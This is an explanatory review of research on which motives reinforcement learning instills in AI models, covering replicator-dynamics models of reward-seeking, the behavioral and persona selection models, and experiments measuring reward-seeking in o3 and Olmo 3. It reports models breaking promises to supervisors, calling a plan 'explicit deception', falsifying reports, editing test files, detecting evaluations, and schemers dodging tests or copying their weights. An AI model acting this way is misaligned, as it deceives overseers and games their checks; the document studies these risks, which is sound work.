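Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a way to account for changes between saved versions of a model, not to forecast them. Calculating w requires both the old model and the updated one, so researchers can estimate w only after the change has happened. Price-equation work on animals has the same limitation.

With the transmission term at zero, the covariance and the measured change estimate the same quantity, and with unlimited samples they would be identical. Their correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that the sampling method works, but it is not evidence for a theory of why some traits spread, because the equation would hold under any theory.

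The experiments give some evidence that people could predict changes in traits. Correlations measured before training indicated which way most of the features would move, though not how far or for how long. In the hint experiment, comparing copying with guessing would have been enough to predict which models learned to copy. Both predictions rely on the assumption that answers gain probability when they earn more reward, which is not part of the Price equation.

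Chance makes it harder to forecast which traits will spread. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small chat model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Before training, it always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After 600 steps, the 60 versions differed noticeably. Some claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project. Chance probably matters less in ordinary training, because in this setup an early accident could change both the model's later answers and the standard it used to score them.

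A theory that predicted the spread of traits would need to identify the causes of w. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research took up this problem in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training pipelines. They hope such measurements will help settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and let developers address the cause of an unwanted trait instead of just suppressing it.

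One possible pressure is the variety of training environments, which could favor strategies that work in most of them, such as seeking reward. An environment is a type of task with its own way of scoring answers, such as a set of programming problems with automatic tests.

### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

An earlier post from 2026, *Physics of RL*, uses a simple mathematical model to explain why variety could have this effect. It divides an AI's answers into two kinds. In a reward-seeking answer, the AI reasons about how to get a high score and acts on that reasoning. In any other answer, it relies on skills for the task itself, which the post calls local skills. Either kind can eventually earn full reward, so reward alone does not determine which one takes over.

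The skill gap is the average reward for reward-seeking answers minus the average for the others. If p is the share of reward-seeking answers and G is the skill gap, the replicator equation gives:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)G

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), grows at the rate G. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are reward-seeking at first, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If this gap of 0.2 stayed constant, reward-seeking answers would reach 50% after about 230 updates with a step size of 0.1.

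But the gap will change, because both kinds of answer improve with practice. *Physics of RL* calls this speed of improvement learnability. At first, 99% of the practice goes to local skills, so they may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking eventually levels off at about 76% of answers if the gap halves every 200 updates, but at about 15% if it halves every 100. Reward-seeking can also dominate without a gap at the start if it improves fast enough to overtake the local skills.

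When a model is trained in several environments, transfer also matters, which is the extent to which a change in one environment carries over to the others. If a model learns to think about the grader while writing code, it may also start to do so when answering medical questions. Knowing how to fix a particular kind of programming error will probably help it less with medicine.

Suppose a developer can run at most 400 updates and divides them equally among the environments. Practice in one environment does not improve local skills in another, so the gap in each environment starts at 0.2 and halves only after every 100 updates spent there. Reward-seeking again starts at 1%. The results depend on whether the tendency to seek reward transfers between environments.

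| Number of environments | Updates in each | Final share of reward-seeking, full transfer | Final share, no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 100 | 76% | 4% |
| 10 | 40 | 92% | 2% |

If reward-seeking transfers fully between environments, every update strengthens it in all of them. Training on a wider variety of environments then favors reward-seeking, because the local skills get less practice in each environment and take longer to catch up. Without transfer, variety works against reward-seeking, which also has to grow separately in each environment, with fewer updates in each.

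*Physics of RL* assumes that training continues until learning levels off, rather than for a fixed number of updates, and examines how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to win. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes. Plotting the required number of environments against the starting probability on logarithmic axes gives a roughly straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required number by about the same amount.

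A fixed budget of updates can prevent this. In the example, even if the gap never closed, 400 updates would multiply the odds of reward-seeking by only about 3,000. If reward-seeking started in 1 in 10,000 answers, it could reach at most about 23% of answers, however many environments the developer used.

The post also reports simulations in which the environments differ from one another. Each environment is a point in space, with more transfer between closer points, and starting skills and learning speeds vary at random. More environments still led to more reward-seeking, assuming that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The result depends mostly on those assumptions, and the simulations do not show whether they are true of language models.

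### Simplifications and objections

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that many of its assumptions are unrealistic:

- Every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and a single number represents the tendency to seek reward in each environment.
- The effects of transfer from different environments simply add up.
- Getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not make reward-seeking answers to the same task any better.
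- The model trains on all the environments at once instead of moving from easier to harder ones.

Assuming that the two skills are separate probably makes reward-seeking look less likely than it is. A model that reasons about how its code will be graded still has to write the code, so it would also benefit from getting better at ordinary programming. According to the post, allowing for this would make it easier for reward-seeking to take over. Training on progressively harder environments did not seem to change the main conclusions in the post.

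One reader of the post thought its model should also include the effort of learning a skill. If a single general strategy can replace many local skills, it saves effort, so it should win even if it is very rare at the start. But if reward-seeking works only when the AI already has the local skills, it adds effort without replacing anything, and the AI would do better to keep improving those skills. On this view, the outcome depends mainly on how much reward-seeking can accomplish without the local skills.

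The same reader pointed out that some general skills, such as arithmetic, have nothing to do with reward-seeking. This seems right, and it limits what the argument can show. Checking one's work also helps with many kinds of tasks and could transfer between them, so varied training might strengthen careful habits as much as it strengthens an interest in the grader. Another reader, who otherwise liked the idea of learnability, noted that more specific drives might make the best strategies easier to find and learn.

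A third objection was that the model combines two separate distinctions: whether an AI plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. Suppose developers reward a health assistant according to a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant could plan carefully to force the user to exercise without ever considering whether it could alter the reward signal. The post's reply is that its distinction is between doing things that happen to earn high reward and thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. Another part of the reply is that a reward-seeker need not behave badly, and might act well in a new situation by asking what a good grader would reward.

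These objections don't undermine the distinction between how often a model uses a strategy and how well it carries it out. In experiments with strategies for made-up arithmetic, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models sometimes improved more by choosing better among known strategies than by getting better at any one of them. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) uses the same framework to separate training that changes what a model does from training that changes why it does it. Puria cautions that we cannot yet predict very well what will happen when developers try to influence a model's motives.

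*Physics of RL* proposes testing its model on language models in which researchers can control the relevant quantities. They could first make reward-seeking reasoning common enough to study and give it a known advantage on certain tasks. They would then train the language model on one environment at a time and measure how far reward-seeking and local skills each transfer to the others. Training on larger sets of environments would show whether reward-seeking can become dominant from a lower starting probability. The results would count against the paper's model if, for instance, local skills transferred better than reward-seeking.

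### Other effects of varied training

Even if varied training favors general strategies, reward-seeking may not be the one that spreads. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motivations that could all do equally well in training. If so, differences in reward can't determine which one spreads, and the result may depend on which is most common in the starting model.

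Developers often alternate between different objectives during training. This variety may produce a generalist, a model that follows different policies in different environments, or one whose strategies keep changing. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that the result depends partly on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to use the same internal machinery in all of them.

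A model's behavior can depend sharply on a label in the prompt, as it did for the model that learned to reply as Alice or Bob. If a model can easily tell a coding test from a medical question, it might think about the grader only in the coding test. This habit would then transfer little to other tasks, and adding environments could make reward-seeking rarer, as in the last column of the table.

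## What motives would such training instill?

A model that thinks about its grader may write the same code, and get the same reward, as a model that simply knows how to program. People who see training by reward as selection therefore disagree about what motives a trained model will have. They disagree partly because reward in this comparison could correspond either to fitness or to a reinforcer such as food.

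### Drives or habits

Two processes explain why a hungry pigeon pecks a disc. Natural selection gave pigeons hunger, a drive that a bird can satisfy with many foods and in many ways, including new ones. Reinforcement then gave this bird the habit of pecking the disc. It may also have given the bird a learned reinforcer, such as the click of the food tray, which strengthens behavior because food usually follows the click.

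If reward in AI training corresponds to fitness, training should build drives. These need not be drives for reward itself, just as hunger is a drive for food rather than for descendants. A model might develop a drive for whatever usually led to reward, such as code that passes its tests. If reward instead corresponds to the food that reinforces an animal's behavior, training should build habits and learned reinforcers.

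The difference between a habit and a drive matters when circumstances change. Suppose a coding model earned reward in training whenever its code passed some tests, and a user later gives it a test that no correct program can pass. A model with a habit would write its usual sort of code and fail, while a model with a drive to pass tests might look for another way, such as editing the test, even if it had never done that before.

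The same ambiguity arises for people. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx describes two demands on whatever serves as reward in people. It should be simple enough to be an innate learning signal, and it should also be something we ultimately try to achieve. The taste of sugar is easily simple enough to be such a signal, but few people would say it is what they ultimately try to achieve.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares a model's desire for high scores to hunger. Hunger is cheap to satisfy today, and good people feel it too, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Redwood therefore proposes giving a model the scores it wants as long as developers do not catch it undermining them. To find out how much is enough, developers would look for a reward that the model values about as much as a 99% chance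 of its favorite outcome among those they could easily provide.

The proposal works only if training has built something like a drive, because a habit gives it nothing to satisfy. An informal trial was inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, but in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for completing the task.

### Turner's case against reward as a goal

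The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, and that it does not automatically give a model the goal of getting reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about trash at the time, so the reward strengthens computations for recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened that motive. If the robot wants the trash put away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because the reward from pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

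Turner also rejected the inference that selecting for reward must produce a model that pursues reward. Natural selection favored genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things that used to accompany it. Similarly, training reinforces pursuing anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as pursuing reward itself. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

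This last point is sound, but it doesn't make reward-seeking any less likely than the alternatives. The comparison with evolution is also weaker for language models. Our early ancestors could not think about genetic fitness, so natural selection could not favor such thoughts, but a language model has learned about reward from text before its reward training begins.

Turner acknowledged this in 2025. He withdrew an earlier argument that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to become a model's main goal, and he judged reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. But he still predicted that ordinary reward training would not by itself produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He distinguishes that preference from a more familiar kind of cheating, in which a model writes the expected test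 results directly into its code, because a model could do that without caring about reward.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare such motives. Its principle is that a cognitive pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause it to gain influence. In Turner's example, a pattern that makes the robot grab nearby trash leads to reward, so the training algorithm strengthens it.

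A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it. One rough measure they suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

influence = Σₐ q(a) × log(q(a)/π(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the model takes action a, and q(a) is that probability after researchers remove the pattern. Suppose that without the pattern, the model would take each of two possible actions half the time. If the full model takes the first action 90% of the time, the pattern's influence is about 0.51. If training raises that probability to 99%, the influence rises to about 1.61.

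A motivation here is a pattern that favors whatever actions the model predicts will lead to a certain outcome. The outcome can range from gaining long-term power to closing every opened bracket. The term describes how a model behaves and does not imply that anything inside it resembles a desire.

Their main example is a coding model. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that rates answers. In simplified form, their causal graph is a chain:

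actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-term effects

To judge how strongly training favors a motivation, we ask whether a model that pursued its outcome would also increase the motivation's own influence:

- **Passing the correct tests.** This earns a lot of reward, but some tests may contain mistakes, and a model that passes those too earns more.
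- **A high reward figure in the log file.** The log records the reward without affecting training. Good code raises both figures, so this motivation does well until the model is able to edit the log. It could then get what it wants without gaining any influence.
- **Paperclips in the distant future.** A model that wants them has a reason to keep its influence until it can make them, so it will write high-scoring code now.

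Mallen and Shlegeris note that their definition can describe any behavior, since we can always assume a separate motivation for each thing a model does. Like the Price equation, the framework predicts nothing on its own; someone first has to specify which motivations are available and how likely each is at the start.

### Three motives with equal reward

In the coding example, Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could all earn the maximum reward.

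| Kind | What the model pursues | Why it scores well in training | Likely behavior afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Influence itself, or a close cause of it such as reward | High scores are what it wants or lead directly to it | Keeps doing what training would favor |
| Scheming | A distant goal that requires influence | It needs high scores to keep its influence | Seeks long-term power |
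| Patchwork | Many narrow aims, each for certain situations | The aims together produce the best answers | Depends on the aims, and may be much the same as in training |

Fitness-seekers can respond differently to what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants influence after training refuses, because it could lose that influence by accepting.

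Redwood Research adds a narrower kind of fitness-seeker in *Fitness-Seekers*. This model cares only about the return on its current action, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the model can get a reward of 1 now or 1.05 one step later. The later reward has a return of only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so this model takes the 1. A model motivated to get the highest total reward would wait. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, as is standard for language models, the two models behave identically. Redwood thinks the narrower motive may be safer, because it would be nearly impossible to take power with a single action.

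Scheming does not always earn the maximum reward. A schemer might copy its parameters to another computer or deliberately do poor safety research, and it could lose influence if developers noticed either. It might also mistake a test for a real opportunity.

A patchwork of motives can include fixed rules and routines as well as goals, because each part has to work only in its own situations. The patchwork does poorly in a new environment where none of its parts fit. If the model can still work out what would score well there, training in that environment strengthens a more general motive, such as fitness-seeking. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, and then one narrow aim for each kind could be enough.

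The table leaves out the motive that developers usually intend, such as following instructions, because a flawed reward puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose a tenth of the tests are wrong, so that honest answers earn 0.9 and cheating answers earn 1. Under the replicator equation with a step size of 0.1, the share of honest answers falls from 90% to 50% in about 220 updates. If one test in a hundred is wrong, the same fall takes about 2,200 updates. A slightly flawed reward may therefore leave the intended motive dominant when training ends.

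Developers can also remove the disadvantage by changing the instructions, a technique called inoculation prompting. If the training prompt tells the model to pass every test by any means, a model that follows instructions also earns full reward.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from what a language model learns before reward training. To predict text written by and about many people, the language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, who replies to users. On this view, we can largely predict a chatbot's behavior from the Assistant's personality and goals.

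They ask what sort of character would give a particular answer to a particular prompt. Suppose developers train a model on insecure code that the user did not ask for. The invented figures below illustrate how one such example would change the probabilities of three characters.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the insecure code | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 20% |
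| Careless | 9% | 30% | 60% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 20% |

Bayes' rule multiplies each character's probability by its chance of writing the code and divides by the average chance, 4.5%. Selection has the same form, with a character's chance divided by the average as its relative fitness. But here a character's probability rises if it is more likely than average to give the training answer, whether or not it would earn much reward elsewhere. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might write it equally often, in which case their probabilities would not change.

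Experiments fit this pattern. Models trained to write insecure code have later expressed a desire to harm people, but this largely disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to bully if adults praise real bullying, but learns to act if they praise the child for playing a bully in a school play. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century.

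Evidence from inside OpenAI's GPT-4o also suggests that narrow training of this kind drew on characters the model already knew. One internal feature strongly controls the broad misbehavior that follows the training, and the same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

Mallen and Shlegeris can also explain why inoculation prompting works. In their account, it works because it lets obedience earn full reward, whereas in the persona account it works because cheating on request is not evidence of a bad character. The accounts differ more over traits unrelated to reward. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Reward is very unlikely to have favored that answer, but misaligned AIs in stories often have this goal.

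Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains, and describe several possibilities:

- The network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.
- A simple mechanism chooses among characters. It might keep users engaged, for example, even if none of the characters wants to.
- The network itself has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as a mask.

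One experiment is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the operating-system view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether to set a task the model likes (heads) or one it dislikes (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the experiment, the model from before post-training typically gave the two about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected what the model wrote in the user's voice.

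The main argument for the persona model is that adapting an existing character is simpler than building new goal-directed machinery. But reward training can build such machinery from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without any human games. Marks and colleagues therefore expect much longer reward training to make goals that belong to no character more likely, although they saw no clear sign of this in 2025.

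### Why reward cannot break a tie

Equally rewarded motives behave like equally rewarded actions. The replicator equation never changes their ratio, while the ordinary gradient increases the most common one's share relative to the others. Barzdukas and colleagues prove the result for the ordinary gradient with a change of variable. For each policy, let v = exp(−h), where h is its softmax score, so that its share is proportional to 1/v. The values of v for equally good policies always fall by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. If they start at 2 and 3, the first policy is 1.5 times as common as the second. When they reach 1 and 2, it is twice as common, and when they reach 0.1 and 1.1, it is 11 times as common.

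Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader ends up alone, but in their model it does if it starts with any lead at all. The changes in the scores always add up to zero, so the product of all the v's is constant. The v's of the inferior policies grow without limit, so the leader's v must shrink to zero. The v's of the policies that are as good as the leader stay a fixed distance from the leader's v, so they remain above zero and those policies' shares disappear.

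Suppose the intended motive produces 90% of a model's answers at first, and three other motives all earn the same reward, slightly more than the intended motive earns. The table shows the shares of these three motives once the intended motive's share has fallen to 1%.

| Motive | At the start | Replicator equation | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Patchwork | 7% | 69% | 97% |
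| Reward-seeking | 2% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Scheming | 1% | 10% | 0.6% |

The starting figures are invented, and they decide the result. How each motive would behave after training does not enter either calculation.

Barzdukas and colleagues also created a tie in a real language model. They taught it three characters, each of which answered questions labeled with years up to its own cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused any with later labels. The 2024 character supplied 80% of the examples, the 2025 character 15% and the 2026 character 5%. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled 2025, which both the 2025 and 2026 characters would answer. The model came to reply as the 2025 character, the more common of the two, 81% of the time. After further training on questions labeled 2026, it replied as the 2026 character 96% of the time and still refused every question labeled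 2027.

The proof assumes that the policies stay fixed and only their shares change. Real motives can change during training, and two of them are unlikely to earn exactly the same reward in every environment. But the starting point can still matter for a long time when two motives earn nearly the same reward.

### What breaks the tie

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for influences on a model's motives other than the selection of its behavior. The most obvious is how common each motive is when reward training begins, as in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. The persona model helps here because it describes which characters are already available. The intended motive may have an advantage at this stage if developers have described it clearly in the training text.

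Simplicity could favor fitness-seeking and scheming over a patchwork of motives, since one general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones. Redwood Research thinks simplicity favors fitness-seeking over scheming. A schemer needs a way to recognize when high scores no longer serve its distant goal. If high scores always serve that goal during training, training may gradually remove this unused ability, leaving a model that pursues high scores for their own sake.

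Selection for speed also works against scheming, because a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful, a step a reward-seeker can skip. But narrow habits are faster still, so selection for speed favors a patchwork of them, even though selection for simplicity works against it. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is stronger.

Another argument is that scheming might be more likely overall because far more long-term goals would lead a model to scheme than there are ways to be a fitness-seeker. Whether this counting argument works depends on the training algorithm. Suppose ten different long-term goals each drive 0.02% of answers at the start, for a total of 0.2%, and reward-seeking drives 0.1%. Suppose also that they all earn the same reward, which is higher than the intended motive earns. By the time the intended motive has fallen to 1% of answers, scheming drives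 66% and reward-seeking 33% under the replicator equation. Under the ordinary gradient, scheming drives about 2% and reward-seeking about 97%, because each long-term goal is rarer than reward-seeking and has to grow separately. The counting argument also works under the ordinary gradient if the ten goals share the same machinery for scheming, because training then strengthens them together.

Developers also select among whole models when they decide which to release. Suppose they have 100 candidates, of which 60 have the intended motives, 30 are reward-seekers and 10 are schemers. A test for unintended motives exposes 90% of the reward-seekers but only 10% of the schemers, because schemers try to look good. After discarding the exposed models, the developers have 60 intended models, 3 reward-seekers and 9 schemers. The test has cut the share of models with unintended motives from 40% to about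 17%, but three quarters of those models are now schemers.

Training a model to pass the test is riskier than using the test to reject models. According to Redwood, a reward-seeker might learn not to believe the developers' offers. Its motive would stay the same, but the test would no longer reveal it.

Chance events early in training matter too. If developers catch and penalize a certain kind of cheating a few times, the AI may never try it again, even though a subtler version would earn more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find such path dependence somewhat plausible, and accept that if it occurs, their model would be little help in predicting motives.

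### Reflection and change after training

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen agreed in May 2026 that the omission was important and wrote that reflection might be the dominant cause. A person who enjoys meat can decide on reflection to stop eating it, and one could not predict that decision from a history of rewarding meals. A model that can examine its own motives might revise them in a similar way.

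Reward-seekers may be especially prone to this. After training there may be no reward to seek, and a model working out what to do instead could reach unpredictable conclusions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that a new goal would need to arise only once if it could spread between copies of the model, for example through a shared memory. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X as the trait spread this way.

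Testing could easily miss such an event. Suppose one task in a million leads a model to adopt an ambitious new goal. Developers who test the model on 100,000 tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing this happen, but it is almost certain to happen at least once in ten million tasks after release.

The spread of a goal through shared memory is also selection, and in one respect a clearer case than training by reward, because the text that carries the goal replicates. One copy of the model writes a passage, other copies read it, and some of them write it again. The passages that last are the ones the copies keep repeating, and what they repeat may have little to do with what earned reward in training.

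## Tests of whether reward training makes reward-seekers

As long as a grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker gives the same answers as a model with the intended motives. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

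### Teaching a model what its grader wants

The easiest way to change such a belief would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. In one prompt where the grader and the users preferred different code, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized the setup as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, written as if a false claim were true. In one of them, OpenAI's graders give higher marks for list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. The documents covered only what graders and people prefer, with no examples of an AI acting on those preferences, because the models could have copied such examples without caring about the grader.

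Teaching a model one new belief would not be enough to test whether it seeks reward. A model that learns that graders like list comprehensions might conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions.

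The researchers therefore taught each model about a conflict. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The grader gap compares the two:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If the copies write comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap would mean the model sided with users.

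Percentages are a poor scale near 0 and 100, where a rate can't change by much in one direction. The main results therefore replace each rate p with its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the changes from 30% to 70% and from 95% to 99% are both about 1.7.

Højmark and colleagues used three choices of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which took 36 retrained copies of each version of o3.

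### What changed during o3's training

The four versions came from early to late stages of a single training run, which rewarded ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other parties (users, the leadership and EU law) grew between the earliest version and the latest. The gaps among those other parties changed comparatively little.

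The growth was pronounced on short Python problems and on a task that involved breaking a promise. It was smaller on a set of ethical dilemmas and a set of longer programming exercises, and some pairings showed no clear increase.

The team then tested honesty instead of style. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

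| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Results were similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. In one selected transcript from the promise test, the late version called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out anyway, reasoning that graders usually check whether the tests pass.

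The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time without the documents, and the documents did not make it more dishonest. Its behavior changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty, so developers who saw it keep its promises could not conclude that it valued honesty.

### What the controls rule out

The gaps in the pairings without the grader stayed fairly flat, which is evidence against the idea that the grader gap grew because o3 became more responsive to authority in general. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the rest, they would inflate the gap at every stage, but they would not explain its growth, because all four versions read the same documents.

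It is harder to rule out that later versions simply remembered the documents better. Better memory would widen the grader gap even if o3's leaning toward the grader had not changed, and the other gaps would stay near zero if o3 had no strong leaning between those parties. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including the longer reasoning of later versions, and concluded that none adequately explained why the grader gap grew.

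They also tried the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, after training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. Whatever the cause, a gap near zero between users and the grader doesn't prove that a model is indifferent between them.

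Redwood Research supplied a more independent check with two models that had learned during reward training to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. Learning to cheat raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The difference matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster and more openly. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that.

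### A drive, a habit or a means to something else

The results for o3 favor the prediction that reward training can produce reward-seeking over the idea that it leaves only fixed habits. Nobody rewarded the retrained copies for using single quotation marks. A Cross learner, which changes only when it acts and gets a reward, would have kept its old style after reading about a grader's preferences.

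A habit can be more general than a choice of quotation mark, though. A model might have learned to recall whatever the grader checks each time it writes code, but not in other tasks. That habit would be one motive among several, and it would produce the same gap. Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, mostly short programming problems.

The method also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants approval to keep its influence. Both would follow the grader as long as its approval mattered to them.

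The evidence is also consistent with Turner's prediction that ordinary reward training would not make a model reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. One transcript from a late version of o3 comes close to a counterexample. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewards even numbers, and o3 answered 4. However, in tests where the models could see the grader's preference, the early and late versions sided with the grader in only 39–42% of runs, too few to show a reliable preference for reward.

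In a comment on Turner's post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a reader doubts that o3 would take over its own reward signal if it could, and thinks o3 wants to solve the task only in certain coding contexts. But the reader expects reward training to turn sufficiently capable models at least partly into fitness-seekers.

### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

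All the evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on o3, because OpenAI has not released the intermediate versions. They can instead use Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reward training. A participant in ARENA, a course in AI safety research, tried this and reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) that the effect did not replicate.

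This favors the view that reward training need not produce reward-seekers. It does not refute the result for o3, because the two cases differ in several ways:

- **Scale.** Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but it is probably larger. A smaller model may have a vaguer idea of what a grader is, or may learn the documents without using them in its work.
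- **Length of training.** If reward-seeking starts out rare, a short run may end before it becomes noticeable. Suppose it drives 1 in 1,000 answers at first and has a constant advantage of 0.1 in average reward. With a step size of 0.1, the replicator equation raises its share to only 2% after 300 updates, but to 96% after 1,000.
- **Variety of environments.** Olmo 3's reward training covered mathematics, programming, following instructions and general chat. OpenAI has not published the environments for o3. If they were more varied, and if reward-seeking carries over from one to another, the model in *Physics of RL* would predict more of it in o3.

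The method may also have worked less well on Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that reliably affected behavior. Their early models could often repeat a new belief when asked but failed to apply it to a task. They warn that finding nothing in a new model could be the result of a poor setup. Even their own documents produced only small gaps in Kimi K2.5, to which OpenAI's leadership is less relevant than it is to an OpenAI model.

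The effects of scale, training length and variety would be easier to separate if researchers changed one at a time. They could test length by comparing the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, which used the same data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reward training. If length is the explanation, the grader gap should be larger in Olmo 3.1.

### Reasoning about being tested

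Those three weeks did change a related trait, roughly doubling how often the model wrote that it might be in an evaluation, according to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*. Across five safety benchmarks, the rate of such remarks was about 1% during the initial training on text. It rose sharply when the model learned from example answers, fell almost to zero when it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and rose again during reward training.

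In Olmo's case, much of this reasoning came from the examples, before reward training. Another stage suppressed it, and reward training then made it more common. This fits the selection view's emphasis on what is already present when reward training begins.

OpenAI found a similar increase in o3. Its post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, covers part of the same kind of ability training, before any safety training. The post defines metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code is metagaming, even if it is wrong about the tests.

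During this training, the share of alignment-test answers in which o3 mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of its training environments were alignment tests. On ability tests, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

On the task about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Incentives mattered more. In another task, talk of evaluation increased over training when OpenAI told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its release, but not when OpenAI said a low score would.

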